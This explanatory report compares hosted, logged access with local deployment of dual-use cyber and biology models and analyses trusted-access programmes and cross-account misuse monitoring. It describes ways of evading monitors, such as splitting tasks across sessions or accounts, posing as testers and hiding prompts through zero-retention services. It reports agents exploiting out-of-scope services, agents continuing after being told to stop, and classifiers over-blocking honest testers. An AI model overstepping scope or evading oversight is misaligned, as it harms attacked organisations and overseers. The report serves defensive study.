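# Hosted access with logging versus local deployment for dual-use AI models

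## Who holds the model, who runs it and who sees its use

A penetration-testing firm breaks into its clients' computer networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Suppose such a firm asks an AI developer for a model that can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model on infrastructure that it controls, or that a cloud provider runs on its terms, and the firm sends requests over the internet. This lets the developer record everything the firm does with the model. Under local deployment, the firm runs the model on its own machines, with or without a connection back to the developer. The developer usually can't record everything in this case, and the firm has a copy of a model that would be just as useful to a criminal.

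A dual-use AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, defined weights in a 2024 report as the numerical values that a model has learned during training. Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run inference without asking anyone's permission, and can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. A user with hosted access never receives the weights, but types into a web page or has a program send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the answers come back the same way.

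The firm wants a dual-use model, meaning one whose abilities can help with both legitimate work and serious harm. This problem is most acute in cybersecurity and biology. Developers have responded with trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users abilities or whole models that the general public does not get. A partner is an outside organisation that the developer has approved to use a restricted model. In June 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced two models from the developer Anthropic. It offered Claude Fable 5 to customers generally, but limited Claude Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's limits on cybersecurity and biology, to a small vetted group. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme for defenders based on similar reasoning.

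Verified defenders in OpenAI's programme get fewer refusals from its classifiers, the automated systems that judge whether a prompt, a response or a series of them looks harmful. But OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.5 still block credential theft and the exploitation of third-party systems for these users. Penetration testers do similar work every day with their clients' permission. A prompt asking for a working exploit looks the same whether or not the user has that permission, so the developer needs information from outside the prompt: who the user is, what else they have asked for and whose machines are the target.

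### Three questions behind "open or closed"

The labels "open" and "closed", which public debate mostly uses to sort models, are too coarse for this developer's choice. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) break access down into the parts of a model on offer, what a recipient may do with each part, and which group the recipient belongs to. They also doubt the usual alternative, a single spectrum from closed to open, because it can suggest that a model's uses increase linearly along it.

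Deployments of a dual-use model differ mainly in who holds the weights, who operates the hardware and who can read the logs. The logs are stored records of each use, with its prompt, response, account, time, tool calls and classifier results. Hosted access with logging and local deployment are only two of the possible combinations.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who operates the hardware | Who can read the logs |
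|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer, or a company that rents it machines | The developer, unless it has agreed to store nothing |
| A commercial cloud that sells access | The developer and the cloud provider | The cloud provider | The cloud provider, the developer, both or neither, depending on the terms |
| A closed model at a customer's site, with a connection | The developer, plus a protected copy on the customer's premises | The customer, or a vendor on its behalf | The customer; the developer only as far as the terms and the connection allow |
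| A sealed installation without a network connection | The developer, plus a protected copy on the customer's premises | The customer | The customer |
| An open-weight release | Anyone who has downloaded them | Anyone with enough hardware, owned or rented | Whoever runs the model, if they keep logs |

Commercial clouds show most clearly that who sees a model's use is a separate question from who holds or runs the model. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which AWS sells access to models, prompts and outputs for every model before Fable 5 had stayed inside AWS's own boundary, where the developers never saw them. For Fable 5, AWS told customers in June that Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review, and that the data would leave AWS's boundary. By November 2026, AWS's documentation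 page *Data retention* described a different arrangement for the same model on the same cloud: AWS keeps the prompts and responses for up to 30 days and may review them itself, and Anthropic does not receive them.

Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* terms, AWS keeps traffic from OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock only if a classifier has flagged it. AWS keeps the flagged traffic for up to 30 days and does not pass it to OpenAI. Some customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor responses after processing a request.

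Closed weights can also leave the developer's buildings. Google offers its Gemini models for customers' own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, pitched it to organisations that must keep their data on their premises and had previously been limited to open-source models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the customer gets the audit logging. It is less clear who holds the weights. The files are on the customer's machines, but NVIDIA, which makes the chips, says that its confidential computing secures sensitive code in the Gemini models against unauthorised access. This relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that shields code and data from the machine's own operator. If the shielding covers the weights and works as intended, the customer has them on site but cannot read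 or copy them.

According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the customer hosts, controls and manages the sealed version, which engineers call air-gapped. A Google datasheet describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Cirrascale, a cloud company, announced in 2026 that it would supply Gemini in both connected and air-gapped form. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. Neither o3 nor Gemini is an open model, but a developer cannot monitor a model behind an air gap unless the customer carries the logs out.

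Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot decide who runs it or where. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls the distribution. A developer that later regrets such a release can ask websites to take the files down, but people who already have them can keep sharing them.

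### Structured access

Much of the theory behind hosted access goes back to Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, meant to prevent harmful use and to prevent the user from getting round the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the system. Shevlane pairs use controls, which govern who may do what with the system, with controls on modification and reproduction. He considers both necessary because people can use an AI system directly for good or bad ends, and can also rework a system that someone built purely for good ends.

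Shevlane's central argument is that a file of weights is both information and a tool. Earlier discussions of responsible publication focused on which information to share and which to withhold. Shevlane argues that there is no good way to draw that line for a dual-use technology, because a user who knows enough to do the beneficial things also knows enough to do the harmful ones. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the final code needed to generate text. Users could either get nothing out of it or find substitute code online and get everything. The first recipients of information can also pass it on, and nobody can take it back. If people use the tool remotely instead, the developer can set rules for each kind of use and change them later. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, sorting applications into those that were generally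 safe, those that were forbidden and those that it would judge case by case.

Shevlane's concept of structured access also covers models that run on the user's own machine, since some restrictions can be built into the software. A developer can issue licence keys that expire, a crude form of revocation. It can also train a model to work well only with a secret key, which may be stored in trusted hardware, or add weights that ruin the model's performance if they are tampered with. Self-driving cars need local restrictions of this kind because they cannot rely on a network connection. Shevlane still called local deployment "an uphill struggle" and said that it was less secure than the cloud equivalent and gave the developer no way to monitor use directly.

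An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives power to developers, who also have a commercial interest in selling access. Shevlane concedes the risk and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. He also denies that giving everyone the software would distribute the power that matters, because users would gain the freedom to act but no say over how others use the technology. This is a fair defence of structured access with outside oversight, but a developer can host a model without such oversight.

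Later work shifted attention from what developers release to what people can use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability from access and examines access under three headings: resources, technical usability and the usefulness of what the system can do. The paper gives cost figures from early 2025 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. Running it locally took at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors at about $25,000 each, even at reduced numerical precision, or some $200,000 before servers, electricity and staff. Through a hosted API, the same model cost $5 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) of input. A small penetration-testing firm might be allowed to run such a model locally but unable to afford it. A good interface also lets malicious users with few computer skills use a hosted model, so hosting alone does not make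 a model safe.

### What the developer gains by hosting

The developer's case for hosted access rests on four factual claims: the developer can see how people use the model, it can stop misuse, it can repair safeguards that fail, and the weights stay in few places. Any of these claims can be false in a given deployment.

Being able to see how a model is used matters most when a single request looks innocent. Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy requires at least 30 days' retention by default for the company's most capable models, on the grounds that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense* reports that OpenAI may put extra limits on its more permissive cyber models where it has less visibility, as with zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers and some third-party platforms. Logs help only if someone, or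 some system, reads them and can recognise an attacker posing as a defender.

The operator of a hosted service has simple ways to stop misuse. It can authenticate users, limit their request rates and block them at any time, as Solaiman and colleagues note. But blocking an account does not stop the user from using an exploit the model has already written, so the effectiveness of blocking depends largely on how early the operator notices the misuse.

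In its 2026 agreement with the US Department of War, OpenAI relied on the argument that a hosted model's safeguards can be repaired after deployment. The company insisted on "a cloud-only deployment", with safety systems that it runs itself and no models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field. It said this would let it independently verify that its red lines held and keep running and updating classifiers. A fix to a central service reaches all its users, while a sealed copy keeps the safeguards it was installed with until someone updates it.

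A hosted user has no copy of the weights to modify, whereas NTIA observes that adversaries can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning and then distribute the result. Hosting keeps the weights in few places, but a cloud provider that serves the model also needs them on its machines, and each additional site must be defended. Keeping the weights private also doesn't prevent imitation, since users can train a new model on the hosted model's outputs. Shevlane suggests limiting this with quotas on requests.

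### What the partner gains by running the model itself

For a penetration-testing firm, confidentiality is probably the strongest reason to run a model locally. Its prompts may contain a client's source code, network layout and unpatched flaws, so a log of them could show an attacker how to break into that client, and the log would be held by a company the client may never have dealt with. Hospitals and banks have similar concerns. According to InfoQ, Bedrock had passed customers' procurement and legal reviews because of its old guarantee that data stayed inside AWS. Local deployment keeps the data from the developer entirely, but it may not be the only solution. Anthropic plans to introduce, in phases from autumn 2026, a scheme that combines automated safety monitoring with the option of keeping the retained data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Such a design could send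 the developer only safety signals, which are short alerts giving, for example, the category and severity of suspected misuse.

The next reason to run a model locally is continuity. A local model stays available and on the same version without depending on an outside provider, while a hosted one can change without notice, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. A provider can also cut off access. AWS reserves the right to suspend customers who break its terms or fail to answer its questions about their use, and a suspension would immediately disrupt a firm halfway through a contracted test.

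Local deployment also gives a partner more control. If it has the weights on its own machines in a form it can alter, it can fine-tune the model on its own tools and past reports, run it as much as the hardware allows, and stop a classifier from mistaking an authorised test for a real attack. The developer's concern is that the partner could also switch off correct refusals, as could anyone who breaks into the partner's network and copies the model.

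## How partners are admitted and what is recorded when they use a hosted model

Suppose the penetration-testing firm accepts hosted access and applies to OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now also calls Daybreak Access. OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). It recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. The firm needs the other tier, Daybreak Red, because it covers exploit development and authorised break-ins. Red also adds models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity.

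### Getting approved

OpenAI may ask firms applying for access about their cybersecurity capabilities, the work they want the model for and the OpenAI account they will use. On the application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, it also asks whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That last criterion could favour a large security company over a two-person consultancy with equally honest intentions. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. A dishonest applicant can still give a plausible account of itself, and OpenAI acknowledges on the form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

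OpenAI next checks the people who will use the account. Individuals, who can apply only for Blue, must have a paid plan and at least two secure sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key, before they can verify their identity. Enrolment disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message, so a criminal can't get in by tricking the user into revealing one. Organisations go through a separate procedure. In spring 2026, OpenAI let them attest that their own sign-on system resisted phishing instead of enrolling each employee in OpenAI's scheme, in which case OpenAI relies on the organisation's word about its own security.

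Honest applicants can fail these checks too. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, the company removed access from the affected Blue accounts and invited their holders to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI did not say in its notice how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in people who should have been turned away.

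The firm must also agree to a scope of work. OpenAI permits Daybreak users to work on systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test, and its policy on cyber abuse forbids going beyond that authorisation. The firm may therefore use the model on a client's network if the client has agreed. But the agreement is a private contract between the firm and its client, and OpenAI makes the user responsible for staying within it. If the contract has expired, or somebody has mistyped an internet address, there may be no sign of it in the prompt.

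Approval alone does not change how the model responds. An owner of the firm's OpenAI account must switch Daybreak on for a named project, and the firm's software must then send requests with that project's API key, a secret string that identifies where a request comes from. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the firm's name. For GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model, OpenAI requires a further approval and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an agreed list, so a thief would also need to get into the firm's network. Anthropic is going further by requiring first-tier members of its programme for security professionals to stop using API keys by 15 December 2026, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the programme.

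### Screening and answering a request

A tester at the firm now asks the model to turn a known flaw in a client's web server into a working exploit. Classifiers examine the prompt first. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its classifiers as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once alongside the conversation. If one flags the prompt, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the answer and, in a narrow set of cases, can stop the model from answering. The classifiers must process trillions of tokens, so Anthropic has to keep them cheap to run and stop them from interfering with harmless requests.

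An input classifier can let a disguised attack through or block an honest tester. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives some evidence of how often honest testers are blocked on Anthropic's generally available Fable model. Fable's classifiers block penetration testing and exploit generation, and the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1, and it called the new safeguards just as robust. Anthropic made both measurements itself, but if they are right, more than half of the earlier cybersecurity blocks did nothing for safety.

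If a request gets past the classifiers, the model may still refuse it because of how the developer trained it. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the surrounding filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and made available through Red, completed 95.0%. For these tasks, nearly all of the increase came from retraining the model rather than removing the filters. The test covered only advanced tasks, so the result doesn't extend to the everyday defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue.

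A model can also comply and then do more than the tester asked. This matters most for agents, which carry out a series of steps with software tools. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope in 99.93% of tests without a special deployment prompt, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The older model exploited an out-of-scope service in about one test in eighteen. If that happened during a real engagement, the log would show an attack from the firm's account that nobody at the firm had requested.

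For this reason, output checks have to cover actions as well as text. An output classifier can examine the exploit code the model has written, which is better evidence than the prompt alone. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also monitors the GPT-6 Astra agent's reasoning and behaviour for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, and that the system can pause or end the activity. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reported that OpenAI added more frequent check-ins from GPT-6 Cyber to the company during high-risk requests.

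### What the log holds

By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier results, but OpenAI does not present this as a complete list. Some features also store data to work. OpenAI calls this data application state and treats it separately.

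| Item | What an investigator can learn from it | How long OpenAI keeps it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the user asked for, and often the target | Up to 30 days |
| Response | What the user received, such as exploit code | Up to 30 days |
| Classifier results | Whether an automated check considered the exchange harmful | Up to 30 days |
| Application state, such as a saved response or conversation | Earlier parts of the same work | At least 30 days for a saved response; until deletion for a saved conversation |

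These items are useful in an investigation only if they can be traced to an account and a time. OpenAI asks customers who report a fault for the request's ID, its time, and the organisation and project it came from, which suggests that staff can look up a single request. If several testers share one project key, the key identifies the project but not the person, so the firm would need its own records to establish who typed the prompt.

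The record has gaps even with every default in place. Requests to transcribe audio leave no abuse-monitoring log. If an agent sends data to another company's service, that company's retention rules apply to the data. If the tester copies the exploit to a laptop and runs it there, OpenAI has a record of the code but not of the attack. A ZDR agreement leaves a larger gap, but it needs separate approval, and Daybreak membership doesn't include it.

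### How the programmes differ

The main programmes give different answers to the same questions about who gets in and what they may do.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Which models | Which refusals the developer relaxes | What the developer logs | Whether access may be passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Vetted individuals and organisations doing defensive work | OpenAI's general models | Refusals of defensive work, on some models only | Default API logs; no ZDR by default | No |
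| Daybreak Red | Organisations with separate approval | The general models and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval | Refusals of exploit development and penetration testing as well | Default API logs; no ZDR by default | No; clients of partner firms receive the work, not the model |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit | A specialised life-science model | OpenAI offers a specialised model and has announced no set of relaxed refusals | Default logs for use through the API | Only to approved users inside the organisation |
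| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed Project Glasswing | Individuals and organisations for defence; organisations only for penetration testing | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models | More cybersecurity refusals at each higher tier | Retention is a condition of membership | Access is for vetted members |

OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak, route other people's requests through it or build it into a product for customers. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* terms of June 2026 already contained this ban and the same refusal to grant ZDR automatically. Under those terms, a company had to reserve a whole account or workspace for internal security work to keep its customers out. Now a company that also serves customers through OpenAI's API may switch Daybreak on for its internal projects alone. This is more convenient, but one wrong setting by an administrator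 could give customers a model with fewer refusals.

Blue membership also helps less with the newest models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6 Astra it does so only in accounts that also have Red approval, and on GPT-6.2 Astra it makes no difference. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's own results partly support them. On a test of remote exploits, Astra with Blue refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, ETV Bharat reported. Researchers at approved companies can use Red for such work, but independent researchers can't apply for it.

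Security firms that want to use the models for clients have a separate route. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) expanded the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, under which approved firms can use the models in their products, managed services and client work. The partner firm keeps access to the model, and the client receives a list of weaknesses, evidence that an attacker could exploit them, and help with fixing them. Sixteen companies had joined by August, among them Accenture, NCC Group and CrowdStrike, according to Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings*.

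Safeguards in these engagements can include identity checks, a defined testing scope, logging and human oversight, but Help Net Security notes that no fixed set applies everywhere. Unless the partner adds the client's name, OpenAI's log identifies only the partner, and an investigator would need the partner's records to learn whose network was involved. However, OpenAI has to vet only sixteen firms instead of thousands of their clients.

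With GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI puts more of the burden on the partner's institution. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the model in April for qualified enterprise customers in the United States, and in September OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. In its preview-period form, *Request access*, OpenAI looked for a named person accountable for safety, a process for reporting misconduct and controls against misuse by insiders. It also expected the organisation to limit access to people with a defined need and to withdraw it promptly when the need ended. The person submitting the form went through a government ID check. OpenAI thus vetted the institution and left it to vet its own scientists, which works only as well as the institution's controls. A university department with many short-term visitors may find vetting harder than a drug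 company does.

Anthropic chose its first partners itself. In early April 2026, Project Glasswing gave about 50 of them Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own code for flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). The first partners included Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, and in June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. After gaining access, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, limited its first experiments to small datasets because it was wary of sending sensitive government data to a model on somebody else's servers.

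Security professionals have had a more regular way to apply since October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all with access to Mythos 5.1. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as malware analysis and responding to break-ins. Penetration testers need the next tier, Red Team Access, and the highest is Specialized Access. Each higher tier has fewer blocks but stricter identity and security requirements, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편*. Members must also accept data retention.

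The programme now reaches fairly ordinary companies. Interact Software, which makes internal websites for employers, joined at the Defense Access tier to look for flaws in its own platform, according to its announcement, *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026). Biology researchers can apply for Mythos through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in AWS's cloud region for US government work in December, but public-sector security teams must pass the same verification and meet further conditions.

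Some customers can use Mythos without joining the verification programme. Help Net Security reported that companies with an enterprise contract can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they get fixed. A customer who can only order a scan has fewer ways to misuse the model than one who can type any prompt, so Anthropic presumably needs to know less about that customer.

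Both the short list and the later tiers leave out some defenders, who find fewer flaws as a result. The benefit to those admitted seems large. Some pilot participants reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, and the consultancy Booz Allen said that one analyst had reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. Both figures come from the participants, and unwire.hk notes that Anthropic has not published how severe the flaws were or what share have been fixed.

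### Why vetting and logging depend on each other

Without vetting, a log may lead only to an email address created that morning. The developer could close the account, but the same person could open another. If the developer has checked a partner firm's identity and tied each sign-in to a physical key, the same log entry leads to a named company that has a contract and something to lose. This probably deters some misuse. It also lets the developer call the firm to ask what a suspicious request was for, which will usually be a legitimate test.

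Without logs, the developer has only the firm's application to go on. The firm may have told the truth when it applied and changed its business since, or one employee may be selling exploits on the side. To notice a mismatch, the developer needs both the logs and the application, which describes the expected use. For example, if a firm said it tests websites for retailers but its prompts concern power station control software, the developer should ask why.

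Admission checks and logs together still don't show whether a partner had permission to attack a particular machine. A log can contain the machine's address, but the firm holds the proof that the owner agreed. The developer could ask for the contract, but a dishonest firm could forge one, so the developer would have to contact the supposed client to check. For a partner that tests hundreds of networks a year, the developer could realistically do this only for the few requests that look most suspicious.

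Outsiders can't assess how well these admission processes work, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish their criteria only in general terms and haven't disclosed how they weigh them or how many applicants they reject. To judge whether the reviews turn away the right applicants, outsiders would also need to know how many approved users the companies later caught misusing a model. OpenAI says only that "thousands" of security professionals are in Daybreak. A developer may also accept uses outside its programme's defensive aims. The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations, according to The Indian Express.

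## How stored logs reveal misuse that single requests hide

A penetration tester and a thief may send the same request for an exploit, but the tester's next requests will probably concern a report for the client, while the thief's may concern the client's customer records. An investigator with a month of stored sessions from the same account can use that difference, which isn't visible to a classifier that judges one exchange at a time.

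OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists several risks that may become visible only across interactions: users probing the safeguards repeatedly, coordinating across accounts or passing off a threat as routine research, and agents carrying on after their users have told them to stop. One refused prompt is weak evidence, since classifiers block honest users too, but forty rewordings of it in an evening suggest that the user is trying to get around the block. Several new accounts that each ask for one part of the same tool may belong to one person. If a retailer has used its API key for a year to answer questions about deliveries, and requests with that key suddenly concern other companies' networks, someone has probably stolen it. An investigator can find an agent that overstepped by comparing the tool calls in the log with the user's instructions.

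A large provider's logs are too large for people to read in full, so Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. Its investigators also compare spikes in an account's activity with typical usage and check the company's data against outside reports of attacks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Its instructions to the model read like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking with at least 25,000 people.

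### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Because misusers are rare, even a fairly accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which criminals misuse 20, and its classifier flags half of the misusers' sessions and 1% of everyone else's. If each account has one session, the classifier flags about 10 of the 20 misused accounts and about 1,000 of the 99,980 innocent ones. Only about 1% of the alerts are correct, so banning every flagged account would ban about 100 innocent customers for each criminal.

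Now the provider waits until each account has had ten sessions and reviews only accounts with at least three flags. Each of a misuser's sessions has an even chance of being flagged, so the chance of fewer than three flags in ten sessions is 56 in 1,024, or about 5.5%. The rule therefore catches about 19 of the 20 misusers. An innocent account has roughly one chance in 8,800 of collecting three flags, which gives about 11 false alerts. About 62% of the alerts are now correct, with the same classifier. However, the rule delays detection, since a misuser collects the third flag in the sixth session on average.

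The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, so a false flag in one doesn't make another more likely in the next. That assumption fails for security professionals. A penetration tester asks for exploits every working day, and whatever triggered the classifier on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday. Suppose that 1,000 of the innocent accounts belong to testers, that the classifier flags 30% of their sessions, and that it flags other innocent users slightly less often, so the overall rate stays at 1%. The one-session result doesn't change, but about 617 testers now collect at least three flags in ten sessions, and only 3% of the alerts are correct.

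If these testers state the scope of their work, a reviewer can set aside the flags that fit it, which helps the provider tell the testers from the misusers. The last row of the table shows the result if reviewers can clear nine in ten of the testers' flags this way and none of the misusers'.

| Rule | Misused accounts caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
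| One flag in one session | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Three flags in ten sessions, with independent flags | 19 | 11 | 62% |
| The same rule with 1,000 frequently flagged testers | 19 | 621 | 3% |
| The same testers after a check against their stated scope | 19 | 7 | 74% |

The percentages use unrounded counts. The last row's assumption is generous, because a misuser who gave a false but plausible scope would have some flags cleared too. Independence can also fail among the misusers. If half of them write prompts the classifier always flags and the other half write prompts it never flags, the three-flag rule catches 10 of them instead of 19, and more sessions don't raise that number.

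### Measurements of monitoring across sessions

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much a misuser gains by splitting up a harmful task. They tried two such tasks on nine models in 1,080 runs, and counted a run as a success if it produced at least half of what the task needed. With everything in one prompt, 18.7% of runs succeeded. Spreading the parts over one conversation raised this to 26%, and giving each part its own session raised it to 37.4%. Splitting did not help with some models, notably GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

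The proposed detector, Magnet, ignores what users say about their purposes, since anyone can invent an innocent reason. For each user, it keeps an inventory of the potentially harmful components the model has produced, based on a list experts write in advance. New sessions can add to the inventory but never remove anything, so weeks of harmless chat can't dilute the evidence. Once the inventory contains a set fraction of an attack's components, Magnet flags the user and lists those components.

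This would cause trouble for an honest testing firm that runs practice phishing campaigns for its clients. The firm may collect every component of a phishing kit in its normal work, and the provider would again need the firm's stated scope to tell it from a criminal.

Magnet also works from a single user ID and assumes attackers don't spread their work over several accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a user-level defence that relies on the same assumption, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make throwaway accounts harder to get. Trusted-access programmes already have such checks, so this kind of monitoring should work better on their members than on the general public.

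In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied misuse that an attacker spreads over many accounts. They built a system that split difficult hacking exercises among agents, giving each a narrow task that looked like ordinary engineering. A standard monitor, which reads one transcript at a time, caught only 20% of these attacks at modest false-alarm rates. It caught nearly all attacks that split the work within a single transcript.

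Brown and colleagues propose a monitor that groups similar requests from all accounts as they arrive and adds up the suspicion scores within each group. If the total gets high enough, a language model reads the most suspicious transcripts together. This caught the distributed attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitoring, with negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. However, the traffic was simulated, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. The monitor's advantage narrowed as benign traffic grew, and the imaginary provider above has about 5,000 innocent accounts for every misused one.

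Outsiders know little about how well the monitoring on commercial services works. *The Violation State* (2026) reports a small test in which more than 30 ChatGPT sessions triggered copyright refusals, and the account then received no warning and no visible extra scrutiny. This is weak evidence about cyber misuse, because OpenAI may not track copyright requests across an account. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) concluded that methods for monitoring AI systems have substantial limitations and that important gaps remain in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice.

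### Cases that providers found in their records

In the best-known case, Anthropic detected a campaign in mid-September 2025 by a group that it labels GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The attackers' software split each operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests, a claim that an honest penetration tester would also make.

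Anthropic says it was able to detect the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests at several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. In the ten days after detecting the attack, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It doesn't say when the attack began, so we don't know how quickly it was detected, but the attackers had enough time to get into some of their targets.

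A single blocked request can also lead investigators to a much larger operation. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering a mosquito-borne virus to give it new or stronger properties, which is known as gain-of-function research. It also mentioned a military research institute, which prompted Anthropic to investigate. The company found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

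The platform hid the content of its users' requests by sending them through a service with zero data retention. But its developers used Claude for their own work through accounts outside that service, where they referred to academic researchers as customers affected by the classifiers' blocks. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models.

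In another of Anthropic's cases, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked for supplier searches, price enquiries and tender documents. Each request seemed mundane, but together they revealed a scheme to bring European goods into Russia through other countries. The user also had Claude write briefings that openly discussed evading trade controls. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes similar internal paperwork. A group of accounts running an influence campaign asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how the operation tried to stay hidden.

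Investigators often need evidence from outside the log too. OpenAI (2025) connected several accounts that were developing malware to one Russian-speaking operator, and linked the accounts to criminal groups partly through Telegram posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. In the last two cases the provider's own monitoring hadn't flagged the activity, but investigators could search stored records once they had a lead.

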